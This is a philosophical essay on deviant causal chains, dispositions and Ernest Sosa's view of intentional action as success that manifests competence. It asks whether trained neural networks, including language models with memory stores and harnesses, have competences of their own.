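# Action as the manifestation of competence, and whether trained neural networks have skills of their own

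## The problem of deviant causes, and the basics of trained networks

The philosophy of action studies the difference between what a person does and what merely happens to them. Ludwig Wittgenstein posed its central question by asking what is left over when the fact that a man's arm goes up is subtracted from the fact that he raises it. Some philosophers answer by appealing to skill. They hold that an outcome is a person's intentional action, and not a fluke, when it displays the person's competence at bringing about outcomes of that kind. Ernest Sosa, an American philosopher best known for his work on knowledge, has developed the most detailed version of this view.

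Philosophers developed these accounts with human beings in mind. The same question arises for artificial neural networks because they acquire their abilities through training, without a programmer writing them in. Whether a network has skills of its own, or only the results of its trainers' skill, depends partly on what a skill is and what it takes for a success to come from one.

### Deviant causal chains

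The most widely held theory of intentional action is the causal theory, according to which behaviour is an intentional action when the agent's intention or reasons for acting cause it. Its modern form goes back to a 1963 paper by the philosopher Donald Davidson, which opens his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

Davidson takes a reason to be a desire for some end together with a belief that the action will serve it. He brought in causation because a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry gives the example of Larry, who goes to the barber's shop. He wants a haircut, but he also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that the barber sells it. Either reason would make sense of the trip, but suppose he went only for the haircut. Davidson explains this by saying that the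 desire for a haircut caused the trip and the desire for soda did not.

So the theory needs causation, but a case of Sosa's shows that causation is not enough. A waiter intends to knock over a stack of dishes. The intention unnerves him so badly that he staggers into the dishes and knocks them over. His intention caused the result he intended, but he did not knock the dishes over intentionally, because he had lost his balance. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, in which an intention causes the intended result but in a way that keeps the result from being an intentional action.

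Davidson discussed two cases in a 1973 essay, "Freedom to Act". In one, which he took from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone he means to kill. The bullet misses by a long way, but the noise startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death as they flee. In the other, a climber holding a second man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. He knows that loosening his grip would achieve this, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens.

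The causal chains go wrong at different points. The gunman intentionally fired at his victim, and only the later events departed from his plan, whereas the climber did nothing intentionally. Geert Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, follows John Bishop in calling the gunman's case "non-basic" deviance and the climber's "basic", because the climber's chain goes wrong between the mental state and the bodily movement. The waiter's case is also basic.

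An obvious repair is to require that the reasons cause the action "in the right way". Davidson accepted this requirement but despaired of saying what the right way is. He considered requiring the beliefs and desires to work through a course of practical reasoning, but saw that the same problem would recur. Even if the climber's belief and desire must first produce a desire to loosen his hold, one can still ask how they produced that desire and how it then produced the loosening, because nervousness could intervene at either step.

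He also had a more general reason for giving up. A full statement of the right way would list conditions under which an intentional action of a given type always follows, which would be a strict law connecting beliefs and desires with behaviour. Davidson argued elsewhere that there are no such laws. He thought we use the word "cause" where we would state a law if we had one. In his introduction to the collection, he admits that this conclusion contradicts a footnote in the 1963 paper, where he had hoped for a statement of sufficient conditions for intentional action.

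Keil defends this pessimism by comparing deviant chains to a drug's side effects, which are just the effects that nobody wanted and which no physical science treats as a distinct kind. On his view, deviant chains similarly break no law of nature and share no obvious physical feature. Saying that they depart from the agent's plan doesn't help much either, because plans are sketchy and almost everything we do turns out slightly differently from what we foresaw, mostly in ways that do not matter. The gunman, for example, had no expectations about pigs that events could contradict.

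Other philosophers are more hopeful, and they have tried several repairs:

- Alfred Mele and others require the intention to be the immediate cause of the movement. Keil objects to this strategy that a gap between intending and moving is common in perfectly ordinary action.
- Mele has also suggested that something identifiable goes wrong in the climber's motor control, which physiologists could in principle find. Keil allows that this might work for the climber. It cannot work for the gunman, whose nervous system did everything it should.
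- Christopher Peacocke, Bishop and others require the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. Had the rope been stickier, someone letting go on purpose would have opened his hands differently. The unnerved climber would not.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of these has won general agreement, and rival theories of action may face parallel problems. Keil sets the sensitivity proposal aside because Davidson's theory can use only one event causing another, and the proposal goes beyond that. This is a fair objection for a defender of Davidson's theory, but others can take the proposal as a clue. It concerns what the agent would have done had things been a little different, as well as the actual chain of events, and dispositions are about facts of that sort.

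### Dispositions

A disposition is a property of behaving in a characteristic way when triggered under suitable conditions. Fragility is the standard example, and a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, uses fragility to distinguish the elements involved. Striking the glass is the trigger, and shattering is the outcome. The features of the glass that cause it to shatter, presumably something in its molecular structure, are the causal basis. The glass is the host, meaning the thing that has the disposition.

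The natural first definition of a disposition uses a conditional: an object is disposed to give outcome *M* under trigger *C* if and only if it would give *M* if *C* occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) entry sets out two kinds of counterexample to this definition.

A carefully packed fragile glass does not break when struck, though most people would say that it is as fragile as ever. The packing is a mask, a condition that stops a disposition from showing without removing it. Some philosophers dispute this description. Sungho Choi, for instance, holds that the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without packing.

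David Lewis describes the reverse case. A styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man nearby who hates styrofoam tears apart any dish he hears make that sound. If the dish is struck, it will end up in pieces, even though it is not fragile. The man is a mimic, meaning that he produces the outcome typical of a disposition without that disposition being manifested.

Lewis tried to improve the definition by adding the causal basis. On his version, the object must have some intrinsic property *B* such that, if *C* occurred and the object kept *B* for long enough, *C* and *B* would together cause *M*. The styrofoam dish still counts as fragile under this definition. Its microstructure gives it the distinctive sound, and the sound brings the man, so the microstructure helps cause the breaking. Lewis replied that fragility is a disposition to break through a certain direct and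 standard process, and the man's intervention is not such a process.

In that reply, "direct and standard" plays the same role for the dish as "in the right way" does for the waiter. In both cases, the right sort of property helps to cause the right sort of outcome, but something about how it does so is wrong. This suggests that the problem is not limited to minds or intentions. Sosa's answer starts from this point. He holds that an intentional action is a success that manifests the agent's competence, and that a competence is one kind of disposition.

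Dispositions also come in degrees, which the simple conditional cannot express. A wine glass, for example, is more fragile than a beer mug. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman therefore propose that an object is disposed to give *M* in *C* when it would give *M* in a suitable proportion of the possible cases of *C*. The more fragile object would break in a larger proportion of cases. Critics have objected to the proposal because it is hard to say what a proportion of infinitely many cases is. But it fits how people assess abilities, including those of AI systems, which testers assess by running a sample of tasks and counting the successes.

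### How a trained network gets its dispositions

A neural network is a large mathematical function built from simple units, loosely modelled on neurons and arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number based on the sum. Each weight is the strength of a connection between two units, and a large network has billions of them. The same arrangement of units would compute a different function if the weights were different.

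Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two main stages.

In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of examples. For a language model these are mostly stretches of text. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The training program then looks up the token that actually came next and computes a penalty, called the loss. If the model gave that token probability *p*, the loss is *L* = −log *p*, which is near zero when *p* is near one and grows as *p* shrinks. For every weight *w*, the program calculates how the loss would change if *w* rose slightly, and moves *w* a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

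*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

*η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. In practice the program averages over many passages and repeats the procedure for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues text well and has picked up a great deal of information and structure, since both help with prediction.

Post-training then adjusts the base model. Developers may train it further on chosen examples, such as good answers to medical questions. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, each output receives a score, and the training program changes the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores track people's preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, they depend on a check of the result,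 such as whether the answer to a mathematical problem is right or whether a piece of code passes its tests. The "reward" is a number used to update the weights, and the procedure doesn't require the network to want it.

The vocabulary of dispositions applies fairly easily to trained networks. The trigger is an input, the outcome is an output, and the causal basis is the weights together with the arrangement of units. The disposition is usually probabilistic, because most systems pick each token partly at random. Unlike with the glass, people shaped this basis on purpose, though indirectly, by choosing the data, the scoring and the arrangement of units. They generally cannot say which weights are responsible for a given ability.

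After training, developers release the model, and its weights normally stay fixed. A conversation changes the model's input but not its weights. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) points out that a deployed agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with software tools, is therefore usually as capable on its last day as on its first. One exception is a research system described in *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), which stores an agent's experiences and keeps updating its weights while it is in service. On the adversarial task in that paper, what the agent learned this way carried over to later scenarios better than when the experiences were left in its input, and the agent forgot less.

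Behaviour can also improve without any change to the weights, because people rarely use a model on its own. The safety report distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with an interface, web access and other software. Tablan and his co-authors, who work for a company that makes memory software for AI agents, tested one such addition. They gave agents 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank, with four attempts at each and about 700 policy documents to search. After a failed attempt, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a short rule into an external store, which it could search on later attempts. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 24.8% of attempts without the store and 39.7% with it.

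Part of that gain is less impressive because the later attempts were at the same tasks, and the correction had supplied the solution. The result for Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, is more telling. Its feedback indicated only whether each attempt had succeeded, yet its success rate rose to 1.6 times the baseline. Each model also benefited from the other's store. Using the store that Sonnet had built from corrections raised Mistral Large's success rate by about 22 percentage points, and using Mistral Large's store raised Sonnet's by about 7.

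Suppose Mistral Large settles a customer's request correctly by following a rule that Sonnet wrote. This success may manifest a competence, or the right result may have come about in some other way, as it did for the waiter. If it does manifest a competence, that competence might belong to the weights, or to the model and its store together. It might belong to the people who designed and trained the model, if their part in making it keeps the competence from being the model's own. It might also belong to several of these at once.

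## Sosa's answer: an intentional action is a success that manifests competence

Sosa's theory starts from what he calls a performance, which is anything that someone or something does or undergoes with an aim, so that it can succeed or fail. Examples include an archer's shot, a belief, whose aim is truth, and an intention, whose aim is that the intended thing happen. Nobody has to have the aim in mind, and Sosa is willing to speak, for example, of a heart's competence at pumping blood.

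Sosa set the theory out most fully in *Judgment and Agency* (2015), where he uses it to explain knowledge and perception as well as action.

### Accurate, adroit and apt

Sosa judges performances, such as an archer's shot, by three standards. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it manifests the archer's competence, and apt if its accuracy manifests that competence. A competence is a disposition to succeed reliably enough at a given aim under suitable conditions. How reliable is enough depends on the task. In a very difficult sport, someone who succeeds one time in five may be highly competent.

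A beginner who hits the bull's-eye with his eyes shut has made an accurate shot that is not adroit. If an expert releases an arrow well and a gust carries it wide, her shot is adroit but not accurate. Less obviously, a shot can be both accurate and adroit and still not be apt.

Suppose the expert releases her arrow so well that in still air it would land in the bull's-eye. A gust blows it off course, but a second, unrelated gust blows it back, and it lands in the bull's-eye. The shot is accurate because it hits the target, and adroit because she aims and releases as an expert does. But it hits by luck, because her competence shows only in how the arrow leaves the bow, not in where it lands.

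This case rules out a simpler definition, on which a shot is apt when the hit depends on the archer's competence. The hit did depend on her competence, because the same two gusts would have carried the arrow somewhere else if she had released it at a different angle or speed. Her competence was therefore among the causes of the hit, but the hit does not manifest it.

Sosa applies the same standards to intentions. An intention succeeds when what the agent intended happens, and it is apt when this success manifests the agent's competence at bringing such things about. On his view, an intentional action is an apt intention. Suppose a waiter intends to knock over some dishes, and his nerves make him stagger into them. He gets what he intended, but the crash manifests his nerves rather than an ability to knock things over at will.

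Davidson's gunman intended to fire and did so competently, so his firing was an intentional action. He also intended to kill, and his victim died, but the death did not manifest the gunman's competence because the pigs caused it.

The same diagnosis therefore covers both the gunman and the waiter, which most of the earlier repairs cannot do. John Searle also tried to cover both, by requiring the intention to stay effective at every stage. Keil replies that the gunman can do nothing to keep his intention effective once the bullet has left the gun. Sosa can agree, because a hit can manifest a competence that the marksman finished exercising before the bullet arrived.

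Sosa thinks knowledge has the same structure. He defines it as apt belief, meaning belief whose truth manifests the believer's competence. Someone who reads the time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier gets a true belief, and may read the clock face well, but doesn't know the time. The belief is true because of when the clock happened to stop, so its truth doesn't manifest the person's competence. Philosophers call examples of this kind Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who published two of them in 1963.

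Perception has deviant cases too. Keil mentions one from David Lewis, in which the scene before someone's eyes happens to cause a hallucination that matches it, but the person does not see the scene. In the short paper *On Metaphysical Analysis*, Sosa (2015) offers a single solution for action, perception and knowledge.

### The zapped glass

The solution depends on manifestation, which Sosa explains with an example that involves no competence. A fine wine glass is falling towards a hard floor. Just before it lands, a man called the "zapper" shatters it with a ray gun because he knows that it is fragile. Shepherd's *The Shape of Agency* (2021) reports a version in which the ray is strong enough to shatter an iron dumbbell.

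Unlike Lewis's styrofoam dish, the wine glass is fragile, and it broke partly because it was fragile, since the zapper acted on his knowledge of its fragility. Even so, the shattering does not manifest the fragility, because the ray would have shattered a dumbbell too. The same is true if the ray arrives just as the glass hits the floor, before any crack has begun to spread, so the conclusion does not depend on the fragility lacking a trigger.

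The zapper is a person, so the trouble might be that a second person's decision enters the chain. Christopher Peacocke drew a similar conclusion about action. He imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a patient's intention from her brain and stimulates her nerves so that her body makes the movement she intended. Peacocke denied that the movement is the patient's own action, and he proposed that the chain must not run through another person's intentions.

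The rule excludes too much. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* compares Peacocke's example with one from John Bishop, in which an assistant holds together the wires that connect a patient's nerves. The causal chain runs through the assistant's intentional action, but it is hard to deny that the patient moves her own arm. Bishop thought the difference lay in feedback. In his example, information about the movement returns to the patient's brain, whereas in Peacocke's it goes to the neurophysiologist's. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* replies that the neurophysiologist could also pass the information on to the patient. Both brains would then receive it, so feedback alone cannot be the difference between the two cases.

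A follower of Sosa can describe the difference in terms of manifestation. The assistant keeps a channel open, and the movement manifests the patient's competence at moving her arm. In Peacocke's case, the match between intention and movement manifests the neurophysiologist's competence at reading brains and stimulating nerves. This seems right, but it describes the two cases without supplying a test for telling them apart. Someone who regarded the neurophysiologist as an elaborate piece of wire could say that the match manifests the competence of the person whose brain he reads.

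Sosa gives two accounts of manifestation. The bolder one treats it as primitive, meaning that no definition in simpler terms is available or necessary. Sosa says that "the right way", which Davidson despaired of spelling out, is manifestation, a relation we recognise when we see instances of it.

His more modest answer is that we may grasp manifestation the way we grasp politeness, through shared examples. People in a community agree on whether many acts are polite or rude. They learn the difference from examples and extend it to new situations, though none of them could write down a formula for it. They still accept that rudeness exists and that a host's rudeness can explain why a guest left.

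If manifestation is primitive, it is one of the basic relations in the world. The comparison with politeness requires only that people sort cases in much the same way. It allows that someone may find a definition later, and that some communities may sort the cases differently.

### Acting for a good reason

So far the aim of an action has been whatever the agent intends. Mantel (2013), in *Acting for reasons, apt action, and knowledge*, extends the theory to a different aim, doing what there is good reason to do. She calls a fact that counts in favour of an action a normative reason. A person can act in accordance with such a reason without acting for it. For example, Agnes's promise to make breakfast gives her a reason to butter the toast, but she might butter it only because she is hungry.

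On Mantel's view, Agnes acts for the reason when, in doing what it favours, she manifests her competence to act in accordance with reasons. An action can be apt in Sosa's sense without meeting this condition. For example, an archer who deliberately shoots a child in a playground skilfully does what he intended, but no good reason favours doing it.

Mantel breaks the competence down into sub-competences. In her 2018 book *Determined by Reasons* there are three, which Clayton Littlejohn sets out in his review of *Determined by Reasons*:

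- an epistemic one, for forming correct beliefs about the relevant facts;
- a motivational one, for being moved to do what those facts favour;
- an executional one, for doing it once so moved.

The division helps to show where a deviant case goes wrong. Suppose Agnes has forgotten her promise, and a friend who knows nothing about it convinces her, as a joke, that she made one. She correctly believes that she promised, is moved as she should be, and butters the toast. Her motivation and execution are in order, but her belief is true by luck, so her doing the right thing does not manifest the whole competence. In Davidson's example, the climber's belief about the rope was correct, and things went wrong after he was moved to act.

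Requiring every intermediate step to succeed would be too strict. Ted Warfield has argued that people can gain knowledge by reasoning from a falsehood. For example, a speaker counts 53 people in a room of 52 and concludes that her 100 handouts will be enough. She seems to know this even though her count was wrong. Mantel allows for this, since a false output can be close enough to the truth for the rest of the competence to use.

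An example of Shepherd's gives more reason to doubt that each part must be in good order. Harriet, a high jumper, always sees the bar as higher than it is, so she jumps harder and clears it more reliably than she would if she saw its height accurately. She clears the bar intentionally and seems to display competence, though her misperception is part of what makes her good at it. If so, a competence for an action can be reliable as a whole because of a component that is unreliable by its own standard.

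Littlejohn thinks Mantel's account of acting for normative reasons is probably the best available, but he leaves open whether competence and manifestation wholly solve the problem of deviance. He also worries about people who reliably do the right thing on the wrong basis. Kant described a shopkeeper who deals honestly because honesty is good for business. A shopkeeper who cares enough about appearing virtuous might acquire a steady disposition to be moved by whatever good reasons he recognises. If that disposition is enough for the motivational sub-competence, his honest dealing will manifest that sub-competence. Otherwise, a competence must be more than a reliable disposition to get the right result.

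### Is this circular?

A sceptic will say that Sosa has only renamed "in the right way". According to this objection, we first judge intuitively that the waiter did not act intentionally, and then conclude from this that the crash did not manifest his competence.

Part of this charge can be answered. Bishop holds, and Keil agrees, that a causal theory of action must not rely on notions such as action, agency or the exercise of control. A theory that does so is circular. Appealing to manifestation does not break this rule, because the same relation holds between a sugar lump's solubility and its dissolving, and we could make sense of it for a world without agents.

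Competence is a harder case because Sosa has to say which dispositions are competences without first asking which successes are intentional. This is easy enough for archery, since we can watch someone shoot a hundred arrows under known conditions and count the hits. But counting successes is probably not always enough, and we have already seen one reason why in the shopkeeper example.

The other part of the charge is that the account is uninformative even if it isn't circular. Davidson despaired of an informative account because he thought it would have to be a strict law. Sosa's condition isn't a strict law, because it mentions the success itself and so applies only once the outcome has occurred. An expert archer may intend to hit the target, exercise her competence and miss. Sosa can therefore say what makes a success an intentional action without claiming that anything guarantees success.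 To that extent, he can accept Davidson's argument and still say something about deviance.

Keil's own account of deviance also works backwards from the outcome. He compares an intention to a novel, which leaves countless details unspecified. If Flaubert's text does not settle whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, readers cannot discover it. The gunman's intention likewise specified nothing about the pigs. He can specify this detail only afterwards, when he says that he did not mean to do it like that. Keil concludes that deviant chains depart from the course of events that would have matched the intention as the agent specifies it in retrospect.

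There has to be a limit on how the gunman can fill in the blank. Keil borrows Christoph Lumer's test of whether the agent would have acted differently if he had known about the complication. Suppose a goalkeeper brushes a footballer's shot, but it goes in anyway. The footballer would have kicked the ball the same way had he known this would happen, so he scored intentionally. Keil adds that the answer was already fixed before the kick by how the agent would have responded if someone with foreknowledge had asked him. So Keil's account also involves a disposition.

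Lumer's test does less well with the archer and the two gusts. If she had known that the second gust would cancel the first, she would have shot the same way, so the test counts her hit as intentional. But the hit was a fluke, and her willingness to accept it doesn't change that. Aptness fits this case better, since it depends on how the hit came about and not on what she would have accepted.

Keil and Sosa still disagree. For Keil, a causal chain is deviant only in relation to what someone wanted. The wine glass is evidence against him, because breaking on the floor seems to differ from breaking under the zapper's ray, even though nobody's wishes settle whether the shattering manifested the glass's fragility. Keil could answer that the difference comes from our concept of fragility, which we tie to certain ways of breaking, and that the same physical laws apply to both events. This answer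 would fit Sosa's comparison with politeness fairly well, but not the claim that manifestation is a basic relation in the world.

### Luck that happens every time

In the archer's case the second gust corrected the first by coincidence. Lisa Miracchi has devised cases in which the correction is reliable, which Shepherd calls systematic Gettierization. In one, Fred is away on a trip and tricks George by telling him each day the opposite of what happened. George is supposed to pass the news on to Creola, but he tricks her by reporting the opposite of what Fred told him. The two lies always cancel out, so Creola, who trusts George in the ordinary way, ends up with true beliefs about Fred's trip every day. Miracchi judges that these beliefs are not knowledge, although Creola's ordinary competence at learning from what people tell her helps explain why they are true.

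Shepherd adapts Sosa's archer into a parallel case for action. Robin shoots at a target around a bend, where he cannot see it. A strange wind beyond the bend pushes the arrow off course, but the arrow's tail then grazes a tree, which puts it back on target. In those circumstances, shooting as Robin does is a reliable way to hit the target.

As Shepherd reads him, Sosa would deny that Robin hits the target intentionally, because the success does not manifest his competence. Shepherd thinks this relies too much on intuition. He suggests that people who hear about Robin inadvertently imagine a wind that could easily have blown some other way. If the wind and the tree work like this every time, then they are part of the environment, and Robin hits the target intentionally. Many ordinary actions include stages that the agent neither understands nor can adjust once they have begun.

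However, the passage from Sosa that Shepherd quotes is about "lucky gusts", and Sosa might not say the same of a wind that never varies. He could treat a constant wind differently, because he counts the surroundings as part of a complete competence. His main difficulty is saying which surroundings count, which he cannot do just by calling manifestation primitive.

Shepherd's alternative makes circumstances explicit. Suppose an agent has a plan and behaves in a way that matches it to some degree. On his definition, the plan caused the behaviour non-deviantly if three conditions hold:

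- across a suitable set of similar circumstances, that degree of match is normal for the agent;
- the causal route the behaviour actually took leads to such a match often enough across the same set;
- the plan is among the causes.

An intentional action also requires a good plan, which the agent can follow to do the intended thing reliably. We judge that reliability across a set of possible situations. To find the set, we start from the actual situation, hold fixed everything relevant about the agent's condition, and consider how the rest might vary. If an agent is both anxious and well rested, we must hold both facts fixed, because either one alone could mislead us about what he is likely to achieve.

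The definition easily rules out the waiter's case, because staggering is not normally a good way to hit a chosen stack of dishes. It also does better than the requirement that a movement be sensitive to the content of the intention. Erasmus Mayr describes a man who can wiggle his ears but cannot vary how he does it, and another who cannot wiggle his at all but whose intention to do so sets them moving by a deviant causal route. Neither man's movement is sensitive to the finer details of his intention, but on Shepherd's account they differ because only the first could do it again.

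Defining deviance by reliability has drawbacks, though, and Shepherd openly accepts several of them. He imagines an angel balanced on the head of a pin, whose intentions produce completely random movements. Any movement will make the angel fall. If the angel intends to fall and does, Shepherd counts the fall as non-deviantly caused.

He takes a similar line on a case from Alfred Mele and Paul Moser, in which Mike will win $20 unless his next roll of two dice comes up double six. He throws a seven. Mele and Moser deny that he intentionally avoided the double six, since he had no control over how the dice landed. Shepherd compares Mike to a basketball player who makes 92% of his free throws and sometimes misses through no fault that he could have corrected. If reliability is all we can ask of the player, it is hard to ask more of Mike. (Shepherd puts Mike's chances at about 92% too, but they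 are really 35 in 36, or 97%.)

Sosa's description is more natural here. The player's success manifests a competence he built up over years of practice, whereas Mike's manifests a fact about dice. Someone with no competence at anything would have had the same chance as Mike.

A harder case for both Sosa and Shepherd is a waiter who gets so nervous whenever he intends to knock over a stack of dishes that he always staggers into it. If his plan is only to make the dishes fall, Shepherd's conditions seem to hold, and his stagger counts as non-deviant. Sosa can deny that the waiter's weakness is a competence, but since it is a very reliable disposition to succeed, he would then have to explain what else a competence requires.

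Both accounts require judgement. Sosa relies on our grasp of manifestation to determine whether Robin's hit was apt. Shepherd uses a definition instead, but someone must choose the set of circumstances before applying it, and people disagree about whether Robin's wind is a fixed feature or a passing accident. Shepherd's version has the advantage of making this disagreement explicit, so that facts about the wind can help to settle it.

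### Manifesting a desire

John Hyman agrees with Sosa that intentional action should be explained in terms of manifestation, but thinks that an intentional act must manifest a desire. In a 2014 article he argued that deviant chains are a problem for a theory of causation that goes back to David Hume, in which causation is a relation between events that fall under general laws. He thinks the problem disappears once we accept that things have powers and dispositions. He treats desires as dispositions, which Alvarez, in *Desires, Dispositions and the Explanation of Action*, describes as the most common contemporary view of how desires explain actions.

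Schroeder (2019), in *Reasons, causes, desires, and dispositions*, quotes an example from Hyman's later book. A man takes a sleeping drug before driving, becomes drowsy, crashes and knocks himself unconscious. The drug caused his loss of consciousness, but not in the way sleeping drugs do. Hyman thinks the difference between acting on a desire and suffering one of its side effects is of the same kind as the difference between being put to sleep by the drug and being knocked out in a crash it caused.

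Hyman's appeal to desire explains what an agent was acting for, which competence alone does not. Larry, who wanted both a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, was equally competent at getting to the barber's shop whichever of the two he went for. To say that he went for the haircut, we need to say that the trip manifested his desire for a haircut and not his desire for cream soda. But a beginner's wild shot may manifest his desire to hit the target as fully as an expert's does, and if the arrow happens to land in the bull's-eye, we still want to know whether the hit was his doing. A complete account therefore probably needs both desire and competence. Mantel's version comes close, since she requires both the agent's motivation and the execution to manifest a competence.

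In one of his objections to Hyman, Schroeder imagines that he has a half-hearted wish to go on cycling tours and mentions it to an acquaintance, who tells him that the local bicycle shop is in trouble. Out of sympathy, he buys a bicycle there. His wish to go touring caused the purchase but was not his reason for it. Now suppose he has several serious desires at once, including one to impress the neighbours. He can sincerely give touring as his reason, but he has no way of tracing what part each desire played in causing the purchase. Schroeder concludes that if a reason were whatever desire caused the act in the right way, we could hardly ever tell what anyone's reasons were.

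This shows that manifestation is a poor method for finding out people's reasons. Manifestation could still be what makes something a person's reason, just as a glass's breaking may have manifested its fragility even if nobody can reconstruct how.

Another of Schroeder's objections is more damaging to Hyman. A very stingy man might one day give a beggar £50. Schroeder argues that a momentary disposition to be generous wouldn't explain this, because we cite dispositions to place an act within a regular pattern. Sosa largely escapes this objection. The stingy man has been competent for years at taking out his wallet and handing over money, and his giving the beggar £50 manifests that competence, however unusual his motive.

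### If manifestation has no definition

Some philosophers would rather explain the right way in more familiar terms. *What we know when we act* (Kearl 2023) appeals to a kind of knowledge that constitutes the agent's ability, as part of explaining what it is for reasons to cause behaviour non-deviantly. Sosa could not easily define manifestation this way, because he explains knowledge as belief whose truth manifests competence, so the definition would be circular.

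Even without a definition, Sosa's account reduces several puzzles to one. If he is correct, Davidson's "right way", Lewis's "direct and standard" process and the matching clauses in theories of perception and knowledge all refer to the same relation. This claim could be false, for example if someone found a success that plainly manifested the agent's competence at achieving what he intended but was plainly not intentional.

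The account also explains why the earlier repairs got most ordinary cases right. People who exercise a competence usually adjust to circumstances and can usually do the same thing again, so sensitivity and reliability are good evidence that a success manifests competence. The earlier repairs treated this evidence as a definition, and they went wrong in cases where competence and its usual signs don't occur together, such as the man whose ears only wiggle one way and perhaps the waiter who always staggers into the stack.

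Sosa's account cannot settle a dispute between two people who fully understand Robin's situation and still disagree about whether he hit the target intentionally. On this account, a score over a hundred arrows can show that an archer is competent, but not whether a particular hit was apt. To find that out, someone has to look at how that arrow reached the target.

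## What a competence is made of, and when a trained network has one

To apply Sosa's definition of competence to a network, we need to know which facts are part of the competence and which are part of the suitable conditions it requires. We also need something to stand in for trying, because his test is whether the performer would succeed if it tried, and a network may have no intentions.

### Skill, shape and situation

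Sosa's main example is driving. A good driver who is asleep has something that a person who never learned to drive lacks. Sosa calls it her skill, or the seat of her competence, and places it in her brain, nervous system and body. She also keeps her skill when she is drunk, but in both cases her shape, meaning her present condition, is bad. If she is awake and sober on a road covered with oil, she has the skill and is in good shape, but her situation is bad. She has the complete competence to drive well only when she has the skill and both her shape and her situation are good.

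"Can she drive?" can be about any of these. An employer asking it wants to know about her skill, while a friend asking at the end of a party wants to know about her shape. *The Virtue Epistemologists. Interview with Ernest Sosa* (2016) applies the same division to competition archery, where distance and light are part of the archer's situation and tiredness is part of her shape.

Buhr, Jansen and Kiesling argue in *Manifesting One's Competences Successfully and Aptly* that a drunk archer who always misses has not lost his skill for the evening, because he only has to sober up to shoot well again, whereas he needed years of training to acquire the skill. This suggests a rough test. If a small, quick change restores success, the failure was probably due to poor shape rather than a lack of skill.

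Sosa counts a reliable disposition to succeed as a competence only relative to a prior selection of shapes and situations, which differs from one domain to another. Adam Carter, reviewing Sosa's textbook *Epistemology* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that we don't test drivers by asking how they would do under water after a gallon of wine, because no community values good driving in those conditions. Sosa can therefore deny that a waiter has a competence if his nerves always make him stagger into the dishes he means to knock over. The waiter succeeds reliably, but only in a state that nobody would select as good shape for handling dishes.

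Carter points out an awkward consequence of this selection. Because Sosa explains knowledge in terms of competence, whether someone knows something will depend partly on what their community cares about. Elsewhere, Sosa lets performers ignore remote dangers, such as an earthquake during a basketball game, because these are no concern of an athlete or a knower as such. Carter thinks a community's values look equally irrelevant to a knower as such. This dependence on community values is less troubling for driving, which people invented for their own purposes, and most of what developers train networks to do is similar.

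Carter also questions Sosa's treatment of Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who took performance-enhancing drugs. Sosa denies that Armstrong's disposition to win was a competence, because drugs produced the shape he was in. Carter replies that enhancement alone does not settle this. It may also matter how someone uses an enhancement and, for mental abilities, whether it has become integrated into how the person thinks. A similar dispute arises over networks, because people supply much of what networks need to perform well.

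### Finding the three parts in a network

Anneborg (2020), in *Computing Machinery and Knowledge*, made an early attempt to divide a self-driving car's competence into skill, shape and situation. The car's skill was what machine learning had produced from real and simulated traffic, its shape was the state of its tyres and fuel tank, and its situation was the road and the weather. He concluded that a successful drive home would be accurate and adroit, and therefore apt. That doesn't follow, because the archer's shot in the two gusts was also accurate and adroit, but not apt. The division still suits a car well, because a car has a body whose condition changes.

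A language model's weights are the natural candidate for the basis of its skill, since they stay fixed from one conversation to the next. The model's shape would include the instructions in its prompt, the settings that control how the software picks each token, and any training to refuse certain requests. Its situation would be the problem in its input and the tools it can use.

The line between a network's shape and its situation is open to dispute. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, distinguish a query, such as a pair of numbers to add, from the text that presents it, such as "What is 23 + 34?" The query resembles the road ahead of a driver, which is part of the situation, while a good way of presenting it does something more like what alertness does for the driver, which is part of the shape. Yet both reach the network in a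 single string of tokens, so the line has to be drawn within the input.

Refusal training is also hard to classify. It changes the weights, which would make it a change of skill. But Harding and Sharadin note that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes few changes compared with earlier training, that a little further training easily undoes it, and that clever prompts get round it. By the test of the drunk archer, then, refusal training affects shape. They conclude that it mostly changes how often a model attempts something, not how well it does when it tries.

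The sampling settings raise the larger question of what exactly has the competence. The core of a language model only scores possible next tokens. Other software turns text into tokens beforehand and uses the scores to choose a token afterwards. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with this core and treat everything else as background conditions, though they regard this as largely a convention. They use the guiding rule that anything fixed across all evaluations may count as part of the model. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, draw the boundary more widely for agents. They define an agentic language model as a model plus its harness, the code that writes its prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of what has happened so far.

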